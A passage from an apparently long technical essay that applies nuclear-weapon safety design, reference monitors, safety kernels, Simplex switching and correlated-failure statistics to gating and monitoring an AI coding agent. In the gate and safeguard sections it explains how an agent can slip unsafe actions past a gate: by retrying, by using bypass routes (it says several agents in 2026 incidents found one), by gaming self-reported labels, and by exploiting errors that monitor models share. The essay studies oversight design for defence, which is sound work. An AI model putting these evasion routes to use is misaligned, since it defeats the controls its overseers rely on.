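No barrier survives every fire, so engineers also rely on the principle of *inoperability*. They choose a part that the weapon cannot detonate without and design it to fail permanently before the barrier or the strong link does. This part, the *weak link*, is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, built with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. In an example from Donnell's slides, the capacitor fails at 300 °F (about 150 °C) and the strong link at 1,100 °F (about 590 °C).

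The two kinds of link protect against different accidents. If a power line falls on an undamaged weapon, the weak link still works, so the strong links have to block the current. If a fuel fire then breaks out, the heat will eventually weaken the strong links, but it should destroy the weak link first.

The fourth principle, *independence*, makes the target probabilities easier to reach. A weapon has at least three safety subsystems, usually one for normal environments and two for accidents. Sandia credits each with a failure probability of at most one in a thousand. It multiplies two of these probabilities to get one in a million for accidents, and three to get one in a billion for normal environments. Wolfgang points out that verifying a one-in-a-million failure probability for a single part would require testing more copies than the laboratory would ever build.

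*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) lists ways to keep the causes of failure separate, including different materials, locations, operating energies and design teams. Other teams then search for dependencies between the designs. The first generation of strong links accordingly came in pairs with different mechanisms. Ideally, each strong link would also have had its own weak link, but Plummer and Greenwood admit that there was sometimes too little space.

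For the coding agent, the release gate would be the strong link. A weak link would be something every release needs that stops working before the gate does. For example, the company could keep its release key in a chip that wipes the key as soon as anyone tampers with the gate's machine.

### The race between the links

In a fire, safety depends on which link reaches its failure temperature first. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004) developed the mathematics for this problem in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*. *Loss of assured safety* means the strong link fails while the weak link still works. The weapon does not necessarily detonate, because energy would still have to get through the failed strong link and fire the weapon.

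Let W be the temperature at which the weak link fails and S the temperature at which the strong link fails. Both vary somewhat from one unit to the next. If the two links are always equally hot, the weapon loses assured safety when S < W.

As an illustration, suppose that W follows a normal distribution with a mean of 500 °C and a standard deviation of 20, and that S has a mean of 700 °C and a standard deviation of 40. If they vary independently, the difference S − W is also normal, with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of √(20² + 40²) ≈ 44.7. The strong link fails first only if the difference falls below zero, which is 200/44.7 ≈ 4.47 standard deviations below the mean:

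P(S < W) = Φ(−4.47) ≈ 0.000004

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. The chance is about four in a million. To calculate it, the laboratory needs to test only enough copies of each link to estimate two means and two standard deviations, rather than run a million tests.

But this small number depends heavily on those estimates and on the shape of the curve far from its centre. If the strong link's standard deviation were 60 instead of 40, the chance would be about eight in 10,000, roughly 200 times higher. If one strong link in 10,000 had a manufacturing flaw that made it fail at 400 °C, that alone would add about one in 10,000 to the risk, and a sample of a few dozen links would almost certainly not include a flawed one.

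The assumption of equal temperatures can fail too. If a fire burns on one side of the weapon, the strong link may get hotter than the weak link. When it is 100 degrees hotter, it reaches its average failure temperature of 700 °C while the weak link is at 600 °C, so the safety margin shrinks from 200 degrees to 100. With the same two links, the results are:

| How much hotter the strong link is | Chance that it fails first |
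|---|---|
| 0 °C | 4 in a million |
| 50 °C | 4 in 10,000 |
| 100 °C | 1.3 in 100 |
| 200 °C | 1 in 2 |

A weapon could lose assured safety in a fire even if both links passed every test of their own failure temperatures, because its safety also depends on where the links are, how heat moves through the casing and where the fire burns.

Helton and colleagues include all this through a function F(T), the temperature of the weak link at the moment when the strong link reaches temperature T. If f(T) is the probability density of the strong link's failure temperature, then

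P(loss of assured safety) = ∫ f(T) · P(W > F(T)) dT

For each temperature at which the strong link might fail, the formula multiplies the density at that temperature by the chance that the weak link is still working, and the integral adds up the results. With even heating, F(T) is T. Otherwise, engineers have to simulate heat flow through the system to find the temperatures, so the argument about two small components depends on a model of what surrounds them.

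Helton and colleagues give an example in which the weak link fails at 310 ± 8 °C and the strong link at 560 ± 18 °C. If both links were always at the same temperature, the chance of the strong link failing first would be about 3 in 10³⁷. In their example fire, however, the strong link heats up faster. When it reaches 560 °C, after about 15 minutes, the weak link is only at about 380 °C. This raises the chance of the strong link failing first to 1.5 in 100,000. That is 15 times Walske's limit for accidents, but the limit is for detonation, and a weapon normally has more than one strong link.

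Uneven heating was a problem in the first generation of strong links. Plummer and Greenwood report that the capacitor was not always close to the strong link, so local hot spots could defeat the strong link before the capacitor failed. The obvious remedy is to put the two side by side so that they are exposed to the same heat.

With several links, the result also depends on which combination of failures removes the protection. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems* (Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry, 2013) checks its formulas with a simple case in which all links behave alike, so every order of failure is equally likely. With two strong and two weak links, the chance that both strong links fail before either weak link is one in six, and the chance that at least one strong link does is one in two. To choose between these figures, an engineer has to know how the links connect to the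 rest of the weapon.

Later work relaxes other assumptions. In a 2022 paper with the same main title, Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry allow for links that begin to degrade and fail only after a delay. A delay in the weak link is dangerous because it gives the strong link more time to fail first. In *Evidence Theory Representations for Loss of Assured Safety*, Helton and Brooks deal with uncertainty about the temperature curves. Their method can express this uncertainty as a range between two values, where ordinary probability would require a single number.

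### What the hardened parts left open

Weaver writes that Sandia's engineers model complete weapons in simulated accidents and physically test both whole systems and parts. The tests help calibrate the models and cover some complex conditions that the models can't handle. But Donnell gives three reasons why testing cannot assure safety: destructive tests cost too much, the facilities to recreate the specified accidents don't exist, and no number of tests could cover every possible accident.

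Engineers also have to analyze the whole weapon to find out which parts matter. Brewer describes an "inside out" method. Engineers start with the smallest set of parts that could cause the harm and list every source of energy that could set it off and every path the energy could take. They then add the next part and repeat the analysis until they have covered the complete weapon. A separate safety department, with its own funding and management, has reviewed the designers' claims since 1968.

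The detonator cables needed extra protection because they have to run from the firing unit into the explosive package. If an accident exposed them, energy could reach the detonators without going through the strong link. Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, therefore added a strong link at the detonator itself. It holds a small explosive pellet out of line, so the detonator can't set off the main charge until the mechanism moves the pellet into place.

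Even a perfect set of links would protect only against what the Walske criteria cover, which is nuclear detonation before the pre-arm signal. The crashes at Palomares and Thule would both count as successes by that standard because no nuclear detonation occurred, even though they contaminated land and ice. Unauthorised use is a separate problem with its own controls.

The engineers also had an advantage that many AI deployments lack, because a weapon that no longer works is safe from nuclear detonation. They could let an accident destroy the capacitor and lose only the use of the weapon. A company can likewise stop its coding agent, but that won't secure a key that has already leaked. An attacker or a capable agent might also look for a way around the barrier, unlike a fire.

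Putting the new parts into weapons took much longer than designing them. Almost every weapon in the stockpile of the 1970s needed to be altered, but the Defense Department and the laboratories were reluctant to carry out such an expensive programme. The parts mostly entered the stockpile as new weapons replaced old ones, and by 1990 only half of the stockpile had them, according to Weaver. Every added safety part could also stop a weapon from working when the military wanted it to, which made the changes harder to win support for.

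Schlosser recounts that Sandia formally urged the government in 1974 to retrofit or retire older weapons, and that officials responded by commissioning studies. A retrofit of the Mark 28, a widely used bomb, began in 1984 and stopped a year later for lack of money. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest weapons still had no strong links with unique signals, partly because their firing systems had no room for them.

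Brewer says that Sandia asserts that its designs meet the numerical safety requirements, but that a standard test programme cannot prove this. About 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that one subsystem meets its target of one in a thousand, and only for one set of conditions. Reaching 95% confidence, the level behind the 3/n rule, would take about 3,000 tests. Sandia therefore bases its assertion on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement.

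Accidents have not confirmed the figures either. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 American nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. Those are far too few to confirm a limit of one in a million. They also provide little evidence about the new features, because the last accident happened a decade before even half of the stockpile had them. There have been no accidents since then, so nobody has seen how the links perform in one.

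The physical argument is still persuasive. A capacitor that fails at 150 °C will almost certainly fail before a steel switch that holds until 590 °C, if both get equally hot. The precise figure of one in a million is much less trustworthy, because it also depends on hot spots, manufacturing defects and overlooked paths that no one has been able to count.

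## When does a guarantee about one component protect the whole deployment?

A strong link in a nuclear weapon blocks the current regardless of what the rest of the weapon does, but software components rarely come with such a guarantee. Computer scientists have been working out the conditions for one since the early 1970s, first to protect military secrets, then to prevent accidents, and more recently to contain controllers that use machine learning.

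### The reference monitor

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locked doors and encrypted lines could not stop a hostile user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. A panel of experts reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that no commercial operating system could stop such a user either, because the designers had expected accidents and errors but not attacks.

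The panel also doubted that testing could show that a system was secure. "Tiger teams" of experts had been trying to break into such systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Even a failed attempt would have shown only that one team had found no flaw.

Instead, the panel recommended building systems around a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the user behind that program has permission. The permissions form a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

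- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs every time, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An attacker who can alter the monitor can switch it off. If the monitor doesn't check some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. If the monitor is too large to analyse, nobody can know that it works correctly or that it always runs.

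Anderson applies this test to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. A hardware check kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the check did not always run, because programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the check turned off. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had broken into it several times.

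The coding agent's release gate could fail in the same way. Suppose the gate checks that a reviewer has signed the source code, and a build server then turns that code into the program customers install. The build server downloads packages and runs a compiler after the check, so a flaw there can put a back door into a release that the gate correctly approved. The build server is therefore part of the *trusted computing base*, the set of all parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The panel had seen this problem with compilers and wanted people either to certify them or to verify their output independently. The company could, for instance, have two separate servers build the program and have the gate compare the results.

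A reference monitor also depends on things it doesn't check. The panel listed user identification, physical security, protected communication lines and working hardware. If someone steals a reviewer's signing key, even a gate that works perfectly will let a forged release through.

In practice, the trusted computing base tends to grow. A *security kernel* is a stripped-down operating system that ideally does only the work of a reference monitor. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, reports that designers usually had to move other functions into the kernel to make it fast enough, and also had to trust some programs outside it. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), he had proposed treating a secure system as a set of separate machines, with physical separation providing part of the security. A release gate on its own machine follows that approach. The company doesn't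 have to trust the operating system on the agent's machine, but it still has to trust the gate's.

### What a kernel can and cannot enforce

In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a kernel could prevent accidents as well as leaks. He concluded that it can rule out certain *faults of commission*, in which a system does something it should not, but not *faults of omission*, in which the system fails to do something it should.

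A kernel controls the software above it only by withholding capabilities. If the kernel offers no way to open a network connection, and no other way exists, no program can open one, however sophisticated or malicious it is. As Rushby explains, a kernel can keep programs apart, limit them to certain channels of communication, or force them to act in a certain order. It can't make them do their work well. For example, the release gate could block the release until the tests have run, but the agent might have written tests that check nothing.

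Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, states two conditions from Rushby's work more precisely. The safety rule must refer only to things that the kernel controls, and nothing that happens outside the kernel may be able to break the rule. If P is the rule and op* is the set of all finite sequences of operations, inside or outside the kernel, the second condition is

∀α ∈ op* : P(α)

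P must hold after every sequence of operations α, including the empty sequence, in which nobody does anything. "No release without a signature" meets this requirement, but "Every urgent security fix reaches customers within a day" does not.

Ammann built a kernel of this kind for traffic lights, where a controller's source code can exceed 10 megabytes. The kernel stores the colour of each light and the time it last changed. It rejects any request that would give two conflicting directions a green or yellow light at once, or that would cut short the yellow light or the pause when all conflicting lights are red. The rest of the software can send it requests in any order without causing a collision. These rules would allow a light to stay red forever, though Ammann notes that an interruption of service is also a safety concern.

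The kernel can't detect every hazard either. A short circuit could turn on two conflicting green lights even though the controller has sent only safe commands. Traffic lights therefore also have a separate hardware unit, which monitors the signals themselves and switches the junction to flashing lights if they conflict. But this unit applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds to every junction. If an engineer has specified 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red at a dangerous junction, the hardware unit will accept a total of 5 seconds, while the kernel will reject it because it has the local settings. Ammann recommends keeping both the kernel and the hardware unit.

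### Simplex

A traffic light can fall back to flashing when something goes wrong, but a moving machine often needs active control to stay safe. The *Simplex* architecture gives it a second controller. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Lui Sha, describes Sha's 2001 version as a switch between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The system gains the abilities of the first without losing the safety of the second. Similarly, in the Boeing 777, an older controller derived from the 747 backs up a newer, more sophisticated one.

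The switching rule only has to check that the simple controller could still keep the system safe after a command from the complex controller. It does not have to assess whether the command is good.

Suppose an AI drives a car at 20 metres a second towards an obstacle, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres a second every second. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. Every tenth of a second, the switching rule checks where the AI's next command would put the car. At 45 metres from the obstacle, holding the speed would bring the car to 43 metres, where it could still stop, so the rule allows it. The next step, to 41 metres, is allowed for the same reason. Another step would bring the car to 39 metres, too close to stop, so the rule switches control to the brakes at 41 metres and the car stops one metre short of the obstacle.

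The safety argument in this example holds however bad the AI is, as long as the rule and the distance are correct and the brakes work. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the simple fallback controller is safe. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control machinery.) Using these checks widens the choice of fallbacks, because many controllers that work well in practice are hard to verify.

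The distance is a harder problem. If the sensor reads 41 metres when the true distance is 39, the car will hit the obstacle even though the rule and the brakes work perfectly. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose putting large AI models behind a Simplex-style switch in vehicles and drones. Their monitors would work from an explicit description of the surroundings, which neural networks help build from sensor data. They warn that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into this description, and that engineers should not treat it as unquestionable truth. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't yet show how well such monitors would work.

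### A gate that gets many tries

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask what a gate must do to keep a system safe when the gate has imperfect information and the controller can be anything. The paper, a purely theoretical draft from September 2026, covers any system that proposes actions to a gate, including language models.

Suppose a gate tests each proposed action and wrongly admits an unsafe one 5% of the time. That may sound like a 5% risk. But an agent that meets a refusal usually tries something else. If it makes n unsafe proposals and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that the gate admits at least one is

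1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

This is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. The agent doesn't have to be malicious, since ordinary retrying is enough.

These figures assume that every proposal is unsafe, so the risk would be lower for an agent that mostly proposes safe actions. They also depend on how the gate's errors are related. If the gate makes the same error on every variant of a proposal, retrying doesn't raise the risk above 5%. In the worst case, no two errors occur together, so the probabilities add up to 50% after 10 proposals and 100% after 20. The company could cap tries at 50 and tighten the test to an error rate of 0.1%, which keeps the total risk at or below 5% in all these cases. Without a cap, independent errors at any fixed rate will eventually let an unsafe action through.

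Wan and colleagues solve this by having the gate decide on the complete set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal. Suppose the coding agent restarts servers to install a release, and the service needs at least six healthy servers to stay up. The gate's measurements show only that between seven and nine are healthy. The agent could safely restart three at once if nine are healthy, two if eight are, and one if seven are. The gate therefore permits only one, which is safe in all three cases. However many proposals the agent then makes, the gate won't admit an unsafe one unless its range was wrong.

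Better measurements would make this gate more useful. If it could rule out seven, it could allow two restarts at once. If the true number might be as low as six, it would have to block all restarts and use its fallback, which might be to leave the servers alone and call an operator.

Let x be the true state of the system, A(x) the set of actions that are safe in that state, and Â the set that the gate permits. An action is safe if it causes no violation and leaves the fallback able to work. The gate fails when Â contains an action outside A(x). Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of this failure equals the probability that the worst possible agent gets an unsafe action carried out.

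The proof takes two steps. If an unsafe action goes through the gate, it must have been in Â, so the gate has failed. Conversely, if Â contains an unsafe action, an agent that knows the true state can pick it. Real agents know less, but a guarantee that covers every agent has to cover this one. The error rate per proposal is therefore the wrong number to measure. A gate that tests proposals separately still permits the whole set of actions that would pass its test, and with 50 unsafe options that set contains an unsafe action 92% of the time.

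### The bound and its conditions

Over a run of T steps, the probability of at least one violation is at most

Γ + Σ εₜ + η

Here Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside the gate's estimated range at some point during the run. The term εₜ is the probability that at step t the gate miscalculates which actions are safe for every state in that range, and η is the probability that the design is wrong, for example because six servers are too few or the fallback doesn't work.

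With illustrative values of 0.001 for Γ and η, and 0.00001 for each εₜ, the bound over 1,000 steps is 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.012, of which the εₜ terms contribute 0.01. If the gate computes its permitted set with a correct deterministic program, every εₜ is zero and the bound falls to 0.002. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping all the statistics in the state estimate. A gate that uses an AI judge to check each proposal goes against this recommendation, because it adds a chance of error at every check.

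None of the three terms depends on the model. Each has to hold for every possible agent, including one that knows the true state and sees the permitted set before it chooses. The company can therefore retrain the model, or replace it mid-run, without changing the bound. A worse model will have more proposals refused and complete fewer tasks. In the original Simplex setting, with one proposal at a time, a known state and a fixed rule, only η remains.

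This result is attractive for a company that changes its model every few months, but it depends on an accurate value of Γ. Suppose the company estimated Γ by measuring how often the gate misjudged the servers while the old model was running. A new model might overload the servers in an unfamiliar way that makes the gate's measurements less accurate, and the old value of Γ would no longer apply. Wan and colleagues make the same point about statistical methods calibrated on the normal operation of one controller. They also show how easily people underestimate Γ. If a gate combines 13 independent measurements, each with a 95% confidence interval, all 13 intervals are correct only about 51% of the time.

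The bound depends on a *no-bypass condition*: every action must go through the gate. If the agent has a 2% chance of finding another route, and would always use it to do something unsafe, the chance of an unsafe action is at least 2% however good the gate is. Several of the agents in the incidents of 2026 found such a route.

An agent can also get around a gate through the information it gives the gate. If the gate skips the full check whenever the agent reports high confidence, the agent can always avoid the check by reporting high confidence. For the coding agent, a rule that waives review for changes labelled "documentation only" would have the same flaw if the agent writes the labels. Using the agent's suggestions to shrink the permitted set, however, is harmless.

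The *design-time certificate*, the argument behind η, has to show that a system will stay within its safety rule if it only ever takes permitted actions or switches to the fallback. Wan and colleagues leave open how to produce this argument and how to determine which actions are safe in a given state. Engineers can use equations of motion for a robot arm, but nobody has a comparable model of what a coding agent's changes will do on thousands of customers' machines. Much of the difficulty of assuring the whole deployment therefore remains in η and the no-bypass condition.

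The mathematics is short and uses standard steps, so the paper's draft status matters less than whether real deployments meet its assumptions. The gate must certify whole sets to guarantee that no agent gets an unsafe proposal through, but a system can be safe without that guarantee, and some actions the gate cannot certify would have done no harm.

### When safe and unsafe situations look alike

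A gate can permit only what it can distinguish using the information it has. The paper's second theorem quantifies this limit.

Suppose a ticket asks the coding agent to add a remote login for the support team. The ticket might come from a customer who wants the feature or from an attacker who wants a back door. The gate should admit the change only in the first case, but its input is almost the same in both.

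Let δ measure how different the two situations look to the gate. It is the largest gap between them in the probability of any pattern that the gate might observe. If they look identical δ is 0, and if the gate can always tell them apart it is 1. Let β be the probability that the gate refuses the genuine request, and ᾱ its risk of permitting something unsafe when the ticket comes from the attacker. Then

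ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose δ = 0.1 and the gate admits 90% of genuine requests, so β = 0.1. Admitting the change is one of the patterns whose probability can differ by at most 0.1 between the two situations, so the gate must admit the attacker's change at least 80% of the time. Reducing that rate to one in a thousand while still admitting 90% of genuine requests would require a δ of at least 0.899.

The 80% applies only when there is an attacker. If one ticket in 10,000 were malicious, the gate would admit a malicious change on at least 0.008% of all tickets. That rate may be tolerable, but an attacker who notices that the trick works can send more tickets.

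In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, the innocent and fraudulent emails have the same text, so δ is 0. A model that writes 90% of the innocent emails will also write at least 90% of the fraudulent ones.

More observations can raise δ, but slowly. For measurements with normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues show that δ after T observations is at most √T/2 times the distance between the two situations, measured in standard deviations. If that distance is 0.2, δ needs at least 81 observations to reach 0.899, and if the distance is zero, no number of observations is enough.

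The company still has other options. It can design the deployment so that the dangerous situation can't arise, for example by keeping strangers' tickets away from any agent that works on login code. It can choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as releasing the new login switched off. Or it can use the fallback and leave the request to a person, who might phone the customer and get information that wasn't available to the gate.

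### Four questions for the coding agent

Before the company relies on a hardened gate, it should ask whether the gate's rule can define the harm, whether the gate can see it, whether every other route is closed, and whether there is a safe fallback. The answers differ from one harm to another:

| Harm | Definable at the gate? | Visible to the gate? | Every other route closed? | Safe fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
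| Release without a reviewer's signature | Yes | Yes, if the gate checks the finished program | Only if nothing else can publish | Usually |
| Signed release with a back door | Barely | Often not | Only if nothing else can publish | Usually |
| Leaked key | Yes, if the store never hands out keys | Yes | Only if there are no other copies | None after the leak |
| Break-in at another company | Partly | Destination yes, purpose rarely | Only if no internal service can pass traffic on | Usually |

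A missing signature is easy to define, so a program can check for it without error. Back doors have no such definition, because the same code may be a feature for one customer and a back door for another. The company therefore has to rely on the reviewer to notice them. If a tired reviewer misses one back door in 20, an agent that keeps resubmitting will probably get one through eventually.

Redesigning a component can sometimes make a harm definable. A credential store that gives the agent a key can't control what happens to the key afterwards. If the store instead keeps the key and logs in or signs on the agent's behalf, the agent can't leak the key because it never has it. Such a store is a kernel in Rushby's sense, which works by withholding something. The agent can still ask the store to use the key for the wrong purpose, and preventing that requires a separate rule.

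The main difficulty with break-ins is detecting them. The start of an attack on another company's server can look just like a routine download, so a gate that classifies connections by purpose is subject to the same inequality as the support login. A short list of permitted addresses removes the need to classify connections, but it blocks some useful ones. A permitted server could also have a flaw that lets it pass the agent's traffic on.

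Someone has to search the whole deployment for other routes, such as old release scripts, emergency accounts and services that reach the internet on the agent's behalf, because inspecting the gate won't reveal them. The coding agent also needs several gates, at least for releases, credentials and network connections, but Wan and colleagues' theorem covers only one. They note that the risks would have to be recalculated from scratch for several gates on separate channels.

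Keeping the old version in service is an unsafe fallback if attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability that the new version would fix. Stopping the agent can also be dangerous. If a gate blocks it halfway through moving customer records to a new database, some records may be left in each database. The Simplex rule applies here as it does to the car, so the gate should let the move begin only if a tested backup can restore the old database after any step.

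## Can the reliabilities of several safeguards be multiplied?

A company that can't make its release gate reliable enough can put another safeguard behind it. Suppose the gate lets through one harmful release in 1,000, and a monitor that checks new releases and withdraws bad ones also misses one in 1,000. If the gate and the monitor fail independently, one harmful release in a million gets past both (0.001 × 0.001). Sandia's engineers multiplied the failure probabilities of their safety subsystems in the same way. Multiplying lets about 3,000 tests of each safeguard replace three million tests of the pair.

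Multiplying is always legitimate with the right numbers:

P(both fail) = P(gate fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the gate has failed)

Independence means that the monitor does no worse on releases the gate has wrongly passed than on others. This assumption is doubtful, because a release that one check wrongly passes is probably hard to judge.

### A small share of common failures

A *common-cause failure* is one event or flaw that defeats several safeguards at once. For instance, the gate and the monitor might rely on the same outdated list of malicious packages.

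Reliability engineers often correct for such causes with a *beta factor* β, the share of each safeguard's failures that also take out the other. If each safeguard fails with probability p, shared causes defeat both with probability βp. Each safeguard's remaining failures have probability (1 − β)p and are independent of the other's, so

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 1%, this is 0.00001 + 0.00099² ≈ 0.000011. The pair fails about 1.1 times in 100,000, eleven times the original figure of one in a million. Even a β of 0.1% would double the original figure. A third safeguard would barely help if the shared cause defeats it too, because adding it reduces only the squared term.

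The company could try to measure the overlap. It would need about 3,000 releases that fooled the gate to show by counting that the monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of them. Collecting those would take about three million attempts, as many as testing the pair directly. It could instead collect releases known to fool the gate and show them to the monitor. This takes far less testing, but it covers only known ways of fooling the gate. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very high reliability, and that the arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

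### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*N-version programming* applies the multiplication to software. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently.

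Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification, and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the screening would not filter out faults shared by several versions. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 results it produced for each input with those of a trusted reference program.

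Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently at their observed rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Some faults also appeared in versions from both universities, so the students could not simply have picked them up in the same classroom.

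Work done separately can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had published the mathematics in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input. It varies from input to input, with an average of p. For two versions written separately,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and each version has a 10% chance of failing on them, while neither fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Even if the two programmers have nothing in common except the problem, both versions fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times p².

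Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and said that UCLA's more disciplined experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied around 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also said they had found no evidence that UCLA's latest experiment had tested for independence. It had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input.

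The reply is partisan, but its best evidence comes from another group. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities also found dependent failures, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report on that experiment, explains that spare machine parts can add a lot of reliability because parts that wear out can fail independently, but it doesn't follow that design faults behave the same way. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

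Knight and Leveson found that voting reduced failures. A single version failed on average 7 times in 10,000, while a group of three failed 4 times in 100,000, about 17 times less often. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed only about once in a million times. An engineer who multiplied the individual rates would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

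### Splitting a strict requirement

Some safety standards allow this kind of reasoning under certain conditions. ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Because developing a complicated part to level D is expensive, the standard lets engineers split a D requirement between two parts that each have to meet only level B, as long as either part can satisfy the requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent.

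Suppose a car must never brake hard at speed without a reason. The braking controller could meet this requirement at level B, and a separate unit, also at level B, could cancel any braking command that the surroundings don't justify. The engineers must look for failures that could affect both, such as a shared power supply, sensor or software library. If both units rely on the same radar and it reports an obstacle that isn't there, the controller will brake and the other unit won't cancel the command. The split is then invalid for the radar, which must meet the original level D.

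The limits on random hardware failures still apply to the complete function after the split. Under the standard, two copies of the same hardware or software are also generally not independent enough. According to Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants suggests that the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every identical copy. By the same reasoning, the software company could not treat two AI reviewers as separate safeguards if both run the same model.

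### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using different models does not guarantee that failures will be independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

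Voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, a single program had produced more than half of all the individual failures, and voting easily corrects for one unreliable program. It helped much less with faults that the programs shared, and at the 95th percentile the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where engineers often want a backup.

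Models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was stronger between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors also became more similar as capability rose among 130 models.

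Shared errors are a problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues show that a model judging answers marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one, so it overrates weaker models, especially related ones. Similarly, a reviewer model can approve insecure code because it would have written the same code.

To measure how much a second opinion adds, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three strong models from different developers (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) which of two responses was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time. If their errors were independent, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of items. Pairs of judges were actually both wrong 7.7 times as often, on about 5% of items. So when one judge was wrong, a second judge was also wrong roughly 60% of the time.

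In the earlier formula, β is then about 60% instead of 1%. If the same β applied to two AI monitors that each miss one harmful release in 1,000, together they would miss about six in 10,000. The second monitor would catch only four of every ten releases that the first had missed.

Using another developer's model did not help in these tests, but using a weaker kind of model did. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always err together. For two judges with error rates p and q and correlation ρ,

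P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The small models were wrong about 34% of the time. If a small model were paired with a leading model that is wrong 8% of the time, both would be wrong on about 3.6% of the items, compared with 5% for two leading models. The small model is therefore the better backup, although it would also object to about a third of the leading model's correct decisions. A company would have to decide how many false alarms its staff could handle.

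Large panels run into the same limit. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, statisticians estimate the number of independent votes to which the panel is equivalent as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

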